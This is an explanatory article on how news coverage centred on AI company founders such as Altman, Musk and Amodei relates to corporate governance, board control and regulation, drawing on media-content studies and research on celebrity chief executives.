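# Founder-Centred News Coverage and Its Influence on AI Governance

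## Who leads the AI companies and who oversees them

Founder-centred news coverage explains what a company or technology does mainly through the character, choices or rivalries of its founder or chief executive. Business journalism has long worked this way, and much AI news now does too, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as its most familiar figures. AI governance is the boards, laws, regulators, courts and public pressure that constrain what AI companies do. Founder-centred coverage influences AI governance if it changes the decisions of the people who exercise those powers.

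The companies discussed here are the few that develop the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Reporters tend to treat a hired chief executive who is the public face of such a company much as they treat a founder, so "founder" is shorthand for both. The legal difference can be important, because founders often hold special shares and hired executives rarely do.

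### Leaders and the power to remove them

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Each of the five companies departs from that pattern in some way. The table shows how each was governed in late 2026.

| Company | Leader | Did the leader found it? | Who can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Yes, with others, in 2015 | The board of OpenAI Group, whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints |
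| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Yes, with six others, in 2021 | The board, on which an independent trust elects four of seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | No; he joined in 2012 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Yes, in 2023 | Formally the board of SpaceX, but Musk has long controlled most of the votes that elect it |
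| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Yes, with others, in 2004 | Formally Meta's board, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect it |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still has one at the top. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. It has this power despite being a minority shareholder. When the two bodies took their present form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares and Microsoft held about 27%. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, notes that only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but that it is not the only body that can dismiss them.

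Altman sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. At the time of the restructuring, all his fellow directors did too, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI committed to moving a second director off the Group's board within a year. The people who oversee the business for the nonprofit are therefore mostly the people who direct it. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY have since joined, in July 2026. An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

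Anthropic went public in November 2026 under a new set of voting rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies file before going public, describes two special shares. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company jointly owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust fills four seats and the general vote fills three, which the founders' share alone decides. Anthropic warned in the filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

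The trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's board, and that majority could dismiss Dario Amodei. He does not personally control the founders' share either. If most of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's power in practice is debatable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, because he reads the rules as letting founders and employees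 together overrule the trust.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five whose leader did not found it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, ran it until 5 August 2026. That day, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, who had joined as a researcher according to Semafor, took over running the unit. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. He reports to Pichai, who is also a hired executive. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes as of 2025.

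The formal power to remove the leader means least at xAI and Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as the Miami Herald noted in June 2026. SpaceX was due to list on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June, according to Grinstein (2026) in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. In the years before the listing, Musk controlled more than three-quarters of SpaceX's votes. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. He put Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of Meta's AI work in 2025 and can dismiss him, but if Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, it would soon face a shareholder vote that he controls. Multiple share classes are common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, by the count that Lichtenberg cites.

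### Four channels of oversight

Removing a leader is the most drastic form of oversight. Directors and outsiders can also oversee AI companies in milder ways, through boards, legislators and regulators, courts, and public opinion.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026.

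Legislators write the rules and regulators apply them, sometimes by agreement with a single company. Under the same memorandum, OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and senior people from the business must be available to meet his office every quarter. In return, he agreed not to object to the restructuring. Officials also deal with the leaders in person. On 29 September 2026, President Trump held a press briefing outside the White House with a group of AI executives, including Amodei and Zuckerberg.

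Courts act only when somebody brings a case, as Musk did when he sued Altman and OpenAI in a case that went to trial in 2026. They also have the strictest rules about what decision-makers may consider. American judges routinely instruct jurors to avoid press reports of the trial, a restriction that directors and legislators don't face.

Public opinion has no formal power over any of the five. Popular AI observed that buying Anthropic's shares or paying for its chatbot does little to change who makes decisions about the product. The public has indirect influence through customers who leave, employees who resign, and voters who reward or punish politicians for taking up an issue. The public's standards for judging AI companies therefore matter. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano urged the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable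 behavior and results", a standard that gives little weight to the leader's personality.

### One event, two stories

Suppose that Tarn, an imaginary AI company, postpones its new model by six weeks. One newspaper reports it like this:

*Ruth Haldane had read the test report three times by Sunday night. On Monday, over the objections of her own head of sales, Tarn's founder pulled the model. Her rivals, who have called her timid before, now have six weeks to overtake her.*

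Another reports it like this:

*Tarn has postponed its new model by six weeks. Its safety committee, which must approve every release, refused to do so after testers found that the model could help a novice break into a bank's network. Tarn's agreement with its regulator obliges the company to repeat the tests.*

Both reports could be entirely true, but they differ in their frame, the angle of a news story, which makes some causes and remedies prominent and leaves others out. The report about Haldane is a founder-centred narrative. It attributes the delay to her conscience and nerve, so a reader who worries about AI will want to know whether she can be trusted. The mention of her rivals' six weeks adds a contest frame, which presents events as a race or a fight and focuses on who is winning. A reader of the report about the committee is more likely to ask who appoints its members and whether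 the regulator checks the tests. Haldane might have appointed all the members, in which case the institutional story would have left out something important.

Coverage of the change at Google DeepMind split in a similar way. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, focused on two men, Hassabis, who had stepped back, and Kavukcuoglu, who now held the power. Fortune (2026) traced the same change to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnt-out staff. Hassabis told employees that he had decided to hand over daily operations to make time for "the big picture". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported the upbeat memos alongside the departure of several senior researchers and a months-long delay to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Some company sources blamed low morale for part of the delay. These accounts are compatible,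 but a legislator who read only about the two men would have learnt little about how Google develops its models.

Coverage can also affect which issues people and officials think about, as distinct from what they think of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named this effect agenda-setting after questioning 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters called most important matched almost exactly those that had received the most space in the news. If the same thing happened with AI, a month of stories about a quarrel between two founders would leave officials thinking about the quarrel, whichever founder they favoured, and not about, say, the testing of models. The Chapel Hill study could not establish that the news had led the voters, however, because editors may have been following concerns their readers already had.

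### Three questions about influence

That doubt hangs over almost every claim that founder-centred coverage has affected AI governance. Such a claim holds only if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

1. Was the coverage centred on a person?
2. Did the people who decide see the matter that way?
3. Did they act differently from how they would otherwise have acted?

Researchers can measure how far coverage centres on founders by counting, for instance, how many articles put a founder in the headline and how many mention a board or a regulator. What decision-makers thought is harder to establish, but hearing transcripts, court testimony, emails and opinion polls provide some evidence. Whether the coverage changed their decisions is the hardest to show, because that depends on what the same people would have decided after reading other news, or none.

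Some coverage of Pichai's decision about DeepMind centred on Hassabis, and Pichai himself presented the change to staff partly as a matter of Hassabis's "life's work and purpose". But Pichai could learn without the press that his models were late or that his researchers were leaving, and he would very probably have reorganised the unit even if no reporter had ever written about Hassabis. The same applies to most boards and many regulators, which have private information about a company before the press does.

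Coverage and decisions can also have a common cause. Zuckerberg's votes give reporters a reason to cover him and Meta's directors a reason to defer to him. A study that compared heavily covered chief executives with obscure ones might well find that boards defer more to the famous, but it would be wrong to attribute this to fame if the famous also held the votes. Decisions can lead to coverage, too. Photographers photographed Amodei and Zuckerberg at the White House because officials had already chosen to deal with AI through the companies' executives.

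Directors' and legislators' own explanations are limited evidence of whether news coverage influenced their decisions. A director has little reason to admit that a magazine profile swayed a vote. A senator may talk about Altman or Musk for the cameras while the staff who draft the bill work from technical reports, which makes the hearing transcript look more founder-centred than the law.

Researchers can get around some of this with experiments. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder had residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watch television news for a week, and secretly edited the programmes so that different groups saw more about different national problems. Viewers who had seen extra stories about weak defences came to rate defence as a more important problem. Because viewers were assigned to groups at random, the editing must have caused the difference. But researchers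 cannot randomly assign news to OpenAI's directors or a Senate committee. For them, the best available evidence is usually a document from before the decision in which they give their reasons, or a comparison with a similar case that the press ignored. Either can make influence from the press more or less likely, but cannot prove it.

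## Why news about AI centres on a few founders

Several researchers have counted how often news about AI names Altman, Musk and other chief executives. An invented example shows how such coverage can come about. Ruth Haldane, the founder of a company called Tarn, tells a podcast host that AI will do most accountants' work within three years. Tarn's press office sends the clip to reporters. One of them has an hour to fill a space on a news site and writes it up as "Accountants have three years left, says Tarn founder". An editor elsewhere asks the head of a rival company to respond, and he calls Haldane reckless, so the story becomes one about a quarrel between two executives. By evening a dozen sites have copied both quotations without interviewing an accountant.

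Nobody in this story has to admire Haldane. The people involved only have to do what is quick and safe in their own jobs.

### Companies put the founder forward

AI companies have plenty of money for publicity, and an interview with a famous founder is among the best things they can offer a reporter. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study of which academics appear in AI news, includes interviews with British technology journalists. One estimated that they received at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Many university press offices cannot match the companies' publicity efforts. Founders can also reach the public without a press office. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the Columbia Journalism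 Review that chief executives were using Twitter to make their own claims and "control the narrative about AI".

The company also has some control over the terms of its founder's interviews. *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide* (James, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI publicist broke into a podcast interview with Altman as the host was asking about a woman who killed herself after talking to ChatGPT. The interruption may have produced a worse headline for OpenAI than the question would have. A host who hopes to have Altman back can avoid such conflicts by not asking. It is hard to know how often this happens, because there is usually no record of the questions hosts decide not to ask.

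Some companies have gone further and bought or built their own outlets. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had acquired TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business hosted by two former start-up founders, John Coogan and Jordi Hays. The show, which had roughly 70,000 viewers an episode, sold for "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to a Financial Times report that Futrelle (2026) cites in *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination*. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", and that his colleague Fidji Simo promised they would keep their editorial independence and choose their own guests.

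Other details of the deal make that promise hard to rely on. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). The Information reported that Simo also told staff the hosts would advise OpenAI on marketing and communications. Coogan's ties to Altman predate the deal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* (2026) quotes him saying that Altman funded his first company in 2013. The purchase may have changed little on air, though. Futrelle, a hostile critic, says the show was already known for soft interviews with Silicon Valley executives.

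The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had tried something similar before. In its early years the firm courted reporters, and in 2015 The New Yorker ran a long, admiring profile of its co-founder Marc Andreessen. When coverage of the firm and one of its investments turned critical, it began hiring journalists to run its own media operation. In 2021 it launched a web magazine, Future.com, which it hoped entrepreneurs would consider an alternative to The New York Times. The magazine closed in less than a year and a half because, according to Futrelle, few people wanted to read relentlessly positive articles. If he is right, companies that want readers still need outlets they don't own.

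Podcasts fall in between, since the host is independent but usually lets the guest talk at length. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, calls them a "significant playground for CEOs to express positive views". Her examples include Pichai and the heads of a biotechnology company and a sports retailer, so the format does not appeal only to founders of AI companies.

### Reporters need something quick to quote

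Finding a new source takes time, and the person may say nothing usable. The journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed said they felt strongly drawn to people who had already given them good quotations. One, talking mainly about broadcasting, said that once you find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Several who worked for tabloids and online outlets had to meet traffic targets, which made familiar subjects safer.

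A chief executive's remark is particularly easy to report. The reporter has to check that the executive made it, which takes only a link to the recording, but does not have to check whether it is true. Checking a claim about what AI will do to employment would take days and a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) points out that specialists are expensive and newsrooms employ few of them, so generalists often write these stories.

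In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Karl Bode uses the title phrase for articles that repeat an executive's claims without context, correction or challenge. His examples include a Fortune headline about Musk's prediction of robot surgeons in three years and a TechRadar headline about Altman's prediction that superintelligence would arrive within the year. Under his mock rules for the genre, the reporter must never challenge the claim, mention the executive's record, quote an independent expert or return later to see whether the claim came true. Bode complains that when Musk offered to help pay the salaries of American airport security staff, many outlets repeated the offer without mentioning Musk's earlier broken promises.

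Bode chose his headlines to make a point, and an article can challenge the claim in its headline, so his essay shows that the genre exists but not how much AI coverage belongs to it. He also disagrees with the British journalists about why it exists. They cited traffic, whereas Bode doubts that many people read such articles and thinks that outlets produce them to please advertisers, event sponsors and sources. If the journalists are right, readers' curiosity about Altman and Musk keeps the stories coming, but if Bode is right, the stories would continue even if readers lost interest. Readership figures for these articles would do much to settle the disagreement.

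### Editors favour a contest

A remark makes a better story when someone objects to it. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of The New York Times' AI articles from January to March 2024 and found pairs framed as heroes and villains: Anthropic and OpenAI, the United States and China, and humans and machines.

Barakat also found that when the paper quoted people outside the industry, the story often shifted back to the technology companies. One article covered a judge's dismissal of a lawsuit by Musk's company X against an anti-hate research group. The reporter quoted the group's head on the right to do research, then turned to Musk's other lawsuits.

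CARMA, the media-monitoring company where Sanchis works, saw the same taste in the world's press in 2025. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* cites CARMA's finding that feuds between technology leaders consistently made headlines, and that a common story cast OpenAI as the "bad guy" and Anthropic as the "good guy". A lawsuit between founders suits this taste. Owliaei, Schenwar and Jeffery (2026), in *Sanders Introduces Bill to ‘Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs’*, found that reporters regularly called Musk and Altman "titans" in a sample of 104 articles on Musk's case against Altman.

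News stories can present AI as a contest without focusing on founders. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study that describes AI coverage in three newspapers as "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens all struggle for power. But founders make a contest between companies easier to tell as a story, because each company is represented by a person and because people readily credit a company's results to its leader.

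### Other outlets repeat the story

Journalists watch other outlets to avoid missing popular stories, and some reuse the quotations in those stories. A tabloid reporter told the Reuters Institute that rewriting an article around quotations somebody else had gathered was "bridging the line with stealing". A person who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in several more without giving another interview.

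Large collections of articles show some of this repetition. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund gathered 15,539 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites and discarded 4,827 as complete or near-complete duplicates. They attribute some of the duplicates to their overlapping searches and others to the common practice of republishing an article with minor changes, such as a new headline.

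Hernandes and Corsi studied 3,560 articles about AI that 13 popular Brazilian outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. Among the ten outlets with the most articles, daily output rose and fell together in every pair, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.73. The outlets may have copied each other or only reacted to the same events. Four days were unusually busy. Google launched its chatbot Bard in Brazil on one, Nvidia's market value jumped on another, and the other two followed new rules from Brazil's electoral court on AI in campaigns. None of the four was linked to news about a founder, though Altman's removal and return were the subject of 143 articles, about 4% of the total.

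### What the percentages are shares of

CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* analyses 12,000 articles that 500 outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk had 27%. Sanchis repeated the analysis with 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. The table compares her figures with those for 2025 and with each company's share of the coverage of AI companies.

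| Chief executive | Share of coverage of AI leaders, 2025 | The same, January–June 2026 | Company's share of coverage of AI companies, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 33% | 28% | OpenAI, 21% |
| Elon Musk | 27% | 30% | xAI, 6% |
| Jensen Huang | 13% | 10% | Nvidia, 9% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 9% | 4% | Meta, 4% |
| Satya Nadella | 5% | 3% | Microsoft, 9% |
| Dario Amodei | 4% | 17% | Anthropic, 17% |

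Altman's 33% in 2025 is his share of the attention that went to AI leaders, not of all AI news. An article about hospital software that names no leader isn't counted. In the 2026 figures, the shares of ten chief executives add up to exactly 100%, so when Amodei's share rose by 13 points, the combined share of the other nine had to fall, even if reporters wrote about them as much as before.

CARMA's other well-known figure is that chief executives made up 43% of "top commentator groups" in 2025, compared with 26% for academics and 20% for regulators. These are shares of the people commenting on AI, whom CARMA sorted into types. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, chief executives featured in "more than one in ten articles", which leaves most articles without one. If they featured in 1,200 of the 12,000 articles and Altman was in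 a third of those, he would have been in 400, or about 3% of the sample. The real number may be higher, since an article can discuss Altman without quoting him.

The 43% figure is also hard to compare with later ones. In her chart for 2026, Sanchis puts chief executives at 30% and "other senior executives" separately at 25%, but in her summary she writes that chief executives accounted for almost half of the voices. If CARMA counted some other senior executives as chief executives in 2025, the apparent fall from 43% to 30% may only reflect a change of categories.

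CARMA sells media monitoring and advice to companies' communications departments, and Sanchis's report recommends that these departments prepare their chief executives for the reputational challenges of AI. CARMA therefore has a commercial reason to find that coverage of chief executives matters, though no obvious reason to favour Altman over Musk. The small sample is a bigger worry. It averaged 24 articles per outlet for all of 2025, far fewer than a large newspaper publishes about AI, so the results depend on how CARMA chose the articles.

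A count of quoted speakers gives a very different picture. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. They identified 1,247 speakers who commented on the technology. Musk accounted for 33 of them and Altman for 32, or less than 3% each. Business people and scientists each made up 30%. Only 17% of the individuals appeared in more than one article. These numbers are compatible with CARMA's, because a newspaper can quote hundreds of teachers, scientists and local business owners and still mention Altman far more often than any other AI executive.

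The New York Times relied much more on industry sources. In Barakat's sample, 67% of the people it quoted worked for commercial technology companies. The fuller version of her study, *Selective Perspectives*, names Musk and Altman as the individuals the newspaper covered frequently. The study covers one newspaper over three months, during which Musk first sued OpenAI. In the Brazilian articles, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all received more mentions than any person. Altman came seventh, with 1,070 mentions, and Musk eleventh, with 798.

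The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* covers about a year of American cable news. Mentions of OpenAI or Altman peaked in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly forced him out. Because the count combines the two, it cannot separate interest in Altman from interest in how OpenAI was governed. Business channels generally mentioned them more than general news channels did, although Fox Business and CNN were almost level.

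### A few voices dominated before Altman

News coverage of AI was already concentrated on a few people before Altman and Musk became its main figures, at least among academics, which suggests that the two men's personalities don't explain the concentration. The Reuters Institute study counted how often the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 in the United States appeared in 114 news outlets from 1980 to 2019. In Britain, the ten most mentioned academics received 77% of all mentions, and in the United States the top ten received 70%. More than half of the academics in each country were never mentioned.

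These ten were mostly not the most cited scientists, and they received 9% of the academic citations in the British group and 8% in the American one. (Ryazanov and colleagues misreport this result by attributing the 70% of mentions to the ten most cited scholars, who in fact received 7.5% of mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.) Ties to industry predicted coverage far better than citations did. The researchers estimate that academics with such ties received about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain, and about 21 times as many in the United States, but they call these estimates very uncertain. Company publicity may explain the difference, but companies may also have hired academics who were already famous.

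Executives were already prominent in 2018, when researchers at the same institute analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that 12% referred to Musk, five years before he founded xAI. It also reports that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior executives. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* instead gives 33% as the industry's share of all sources. By either measure, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities did.

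Journalists were already returning to a few convenient sources, often with industry ties, before ChatGPT. Its release brought much more coverage and gave leaders a somewhat larger place in it. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the release with the six months after, and found that sentences about AI contained relatively more reported statements and more words for positions of power, such as "CEO". That category also includes presidents and lawmakers, so founders can account for only part of the increase.

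### The case that chief executives are quoted because they decide

Reporters have good reason to quote chief executives, who decide what companies do. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, can dismiss the head of Meta's AI work, so a reporter who wants to know what Meta will do next has few better people to ask.

Amodei's rise is the best evidence for this answer. Anthropic had presented itself as the safety-minded company for years, yet in 2025 it received only 4% of the coverage of AI companies. Its share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026, as did Amodei's share among leaders, and Sanchis attributes both increases to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Amodei got into the news through a decision with consequences, after publicity alone had brought little coverage. But the decision also started a fight with the government, which an editor who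 cared only about contests would have covered just as eagerly.

This explanation fits other people on CARMA's list less well. Google received 16% of company coverage in 2026, almost as much as Anthropic, but Pichai, who has the final say over its AI work subject to Alphabet's board, is not among the ten leaders. Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and reported to him, had 3%. Musk had 30%, although xAI had only 6% of company coverage. Some of the difference must come from coverage of his other companies and his political activities rather than his decisions about AI.

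An executive's value as a source also depends on the topic. Altman is an excellent source on when OpenAI will release a model, but he has no special authority on whether today's young people are lucky to be alive, the subject of another headline in Bode's collection. Barakat noticed that The New York Times called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which suggests that working for a company is the normal qualification for judging its technology.

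If reporters quoted Altman and Amodei only because they have power, they would also quote other people with power over OpenAI and Anthropic. Zico Kolter's committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model, and the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board could help decide whether Amodei keeps his job.

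## How a company's results come to be credited to one person

Over-attribution means crediting or blaming one person for results that also depend on other people and on circumstances. A news story does this when it credits OpenAI's results entirely to Sam Altman's drive, because they also depend on thousands of employees, other people's money and computers, public demand for chatbots, and luck.

Newsroom habits explain why Altman turns up in the story so often, but not why readers, or OpenAI's own directors, would accept him as the cause of the company's results. Researchers in management and political psychology have studied that question since the 1980s, mostly with ordinary companies and imaginary ones.

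### The romance of leadership

*The Romance of Leadership* (Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich, 1985) argues that people use leaders to explain events they cannot otherwise make sense of. A company's results usually have many causes that nobody can separate, and the boss's leadership is a simple explanation.

"The Romance of Leadership" (Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich, 1985) reports archival studies and experiments on people's tendency to attribute a company's results to its leader. The archival studies compared how much attention newspapers, business magazines and doctoral students paid to leadership with how well firms and the economy were doing. Newspapers and magazines paid more attention to leadership when business was going well, whereas doctoral students wrote more dissertations about it when the economy was doing badly. In the experiments, participants read about a company whose sales had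 changed by a little or a lot, then rated how far its leader and other causes explained the change. The larger the change, the more they attributed it to the leader, whether sales had risen or fallen.

The participants were not necessarily wrong. The company was imaginary, so its sales had no true cause to check their answers against, and leaders may well have more to do with large changes than with small ones. The experiments show what sort of explanation people prefer, but not whether leaders get more credit than they deserve.

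Two years later Meindl and Ehrlich tested whether crediting a leader makes a company look better. They gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a firm. The figures were the same for everyone, but the sheet credited the firm's success to its leaders, its employees, the market or changes in regulation, depending on the version. Students whose sheet credited the leaders rated the firm as more profitable and less risky. If that result were reliable, a founder-centred story would make a company look better even when all its facts were correct.

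This finding has not held up well. In *The Romance of Leadership*, a later paper that reuses the famous title, Hammond, Schyns and colleagues repeated the experiment with 292 business students and again with 448 working adults. Neither sample reliably preferred the firm whose results were credited to its leaders. Pooling the samples revealed a difference on one of the four measures, an 11-point scale of general favourability. The firm scored 7.38 when its results were credited to its leaders, 7.31 when they were credited to employees and 6.88 when they were credited to regulation.

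Two further experiments, with 589 and 594 adults, compared a male leader, a female leader and market forces as explanations for a company's success or failure. In the last one, Hammond and colleagues also asked whether people would invest in the company, buy from it or work there. The answers depended on whether the company had done well, and hardly at all on who or what the sheet credited.

These replications weaken the claim that credit given to a leader carries over to the company, but not the older finding that people prefer leaders as explanations. They also used an imaginary drug company, so participants had never heard of its chief executive. Buyers already have opinions about Musk, however, and a study of Tesla's sales suggests that they act on them.

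### From admiring coverage to overconfidence

Too much credit for a company's results could also change the leader. *Believing one's own press* (Hayward, Rindova and Pollock, 2004) sets out a model of how this happens to a celebrity CEO, a chief executive who receives wide and mostly favourable public attention and whom the press credits with the firm's success.

The model starts with a firm whose actions are distinctive and consistent. Suppose Tarn postpones three AI models in a row over safety worries while its rivals release theirs on time. If every company had postponed, a reporter would look for a common cause, such as a new regulation. If Tarn had postponed only once, one bad test result would be enough to explain it. Because Tarn does it alone and repeatedly, the reporter looks for something lasting about Tarn, and the most visible candidate is Haldane.

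The reporter then credits Haldane with the delays and with the good results that follow. The profile leaves out the circumstances, for instance that most of Tarn's customers are banks, which don't mind waiting.

Haldane reads the profile and believes it. She becomes overconfident about how much her past decisions achieved and about what she can do next. In the model, this eventually leads to bad decisions, particularly persisting too long with whatever brought the fame. Haldane postpones a fourth AI model because she is known for postponing models, although the tests are clean and Tarn is running out of money.

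This is all theory, and Hayward and colleagues offered no data with it. Any step could fail. For example, an executive can enjoy a flattering profile without believing it, and a sceptical board can overrule an executive who does.

In a related theory, a famous executive may feel bound to keep playing the part the press has given him, even if he doesn't believe the coverage. ASU Now's *CEO fame is not always good news, ASU research finds* (2018) describes a paper about these parts, or "archetypes", which include the creator and the rebel.

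### Who becomes famous, and who keeps the job

In *Why do some CEOs become celebrities while others don't?*, Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues (2021) sorted chief executives into A-list celebrities, B-list celebrities and the rest to test what first draws journalists to an executive. They found that journalists were drawn to executives whose firms departed from industry norms, as Hayward's model predicts. Journalists were also drawn to women and to executives who were not white, which is not part of the model. Self-promotion through press releases and social media also helped, but no one reached the A-list that way without unusual personal attributes.

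Lovelace and colleagues report that celebrity often has only a modest association with performance, or almost none, and that many highly effective executives remain obscure. News coverage is therefore an unreliable guide to who is running a company well. Tim Pollock, who worked on both the model and the test, told Butcher of Academy of Management Today that the press "basically tells the truth" but shapes it into a good story, and that executives get credit for work that takes a whole team.

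Protection from dismissal is the benefit of fame that bears most directly on AI governance. Lovelace and colleagues list it alongside higher pay and more invitations to join boards, but they take it from earlier research and did not test it. Directors may be afraid to lose a man they believe is responsible for the company's success. Even if they don't believe it, they may keep him because investors, customers and staff do, and might leave with him.

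It is hard to tell how much fame protects executives from dismissal, because famous executives often have other protection, such as Zuckerberg's votes at Meta. Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found in 1989 that boards rarely removed founders, or chief executives who held several top titles. Altman, who returned to OpenAI within days of his dismissal, was both famous and a founder, so his case alone is not enough to separate the effects of fame and founder status.

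### What happened to award winners

Magazines' manager-of-the-year awards give researchers a rare chance to separate the effect of an executive's fame from other influences on a company's results, because an award raises the executive's status on a known date and changes nothing else about the company. But magazines choose executives who have just had superb years, which usually involve some luck, so the next few years will probably be worse even if the award has no effect.

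In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) compared chief executives who won national awards with similar executives who didn't. The awards came from Business Week, Financial World, Forbes and other outlets. They estimated every chief executive's chance of winning from the firm's size, past returns and industry, and from the executive's age, sex and time in the job. They then paired each of 264 award cases with the non-winner whose estimated chance was closest.

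In the three years after the award, the winners' shares did worse than their pairs' by 15% to 26%, depending on the method. The 15% figure deserves more trust because it comes from a comparison that matched the firms directly on past returns and the other characteristics. Matching on past returns matters because the winners' shares had risen more over about two years before the award, by 114% on average against 72% for their pairs, so they had further to fall. The winners' profits, measured against assets, also fell about twice as far as their pairs', but that difference was not statistically significant.

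The winners' total pay, by contrast, rose by 44% around the time of the award, an average of $7.8 million, while their pairs' pay did not rise. All of the increase came in shares and options. Executives with three or more awards were over three times as likely as the average to publish a book in a given year, and 6.8% of winners sat on at least five outside boards, against 3.2% of other executives. Winners also had slightly better golf handicaps. Malmendier and Tate warn that the results for books and boards are fragile, because both are rare. They also found that winners' companies were more likely to report earnings that matched analysts' forecasts to the cent, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures.

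This supports the last link in Hayward's model, since fame came before worse results. It is weaker support for the middle links, because an executive can take more pay and play more golf without an exaggerated belief in his own ability. A 1997 study by Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick of 106 large acquisitions gives better evidence of overconfidence. It found that companies whose chief executives had recently received more praise in the press paid higher premiums for the firms they bought. But praise was not randomly assigned, and executives with good reasons to expect a successful merger may also attract more of it.

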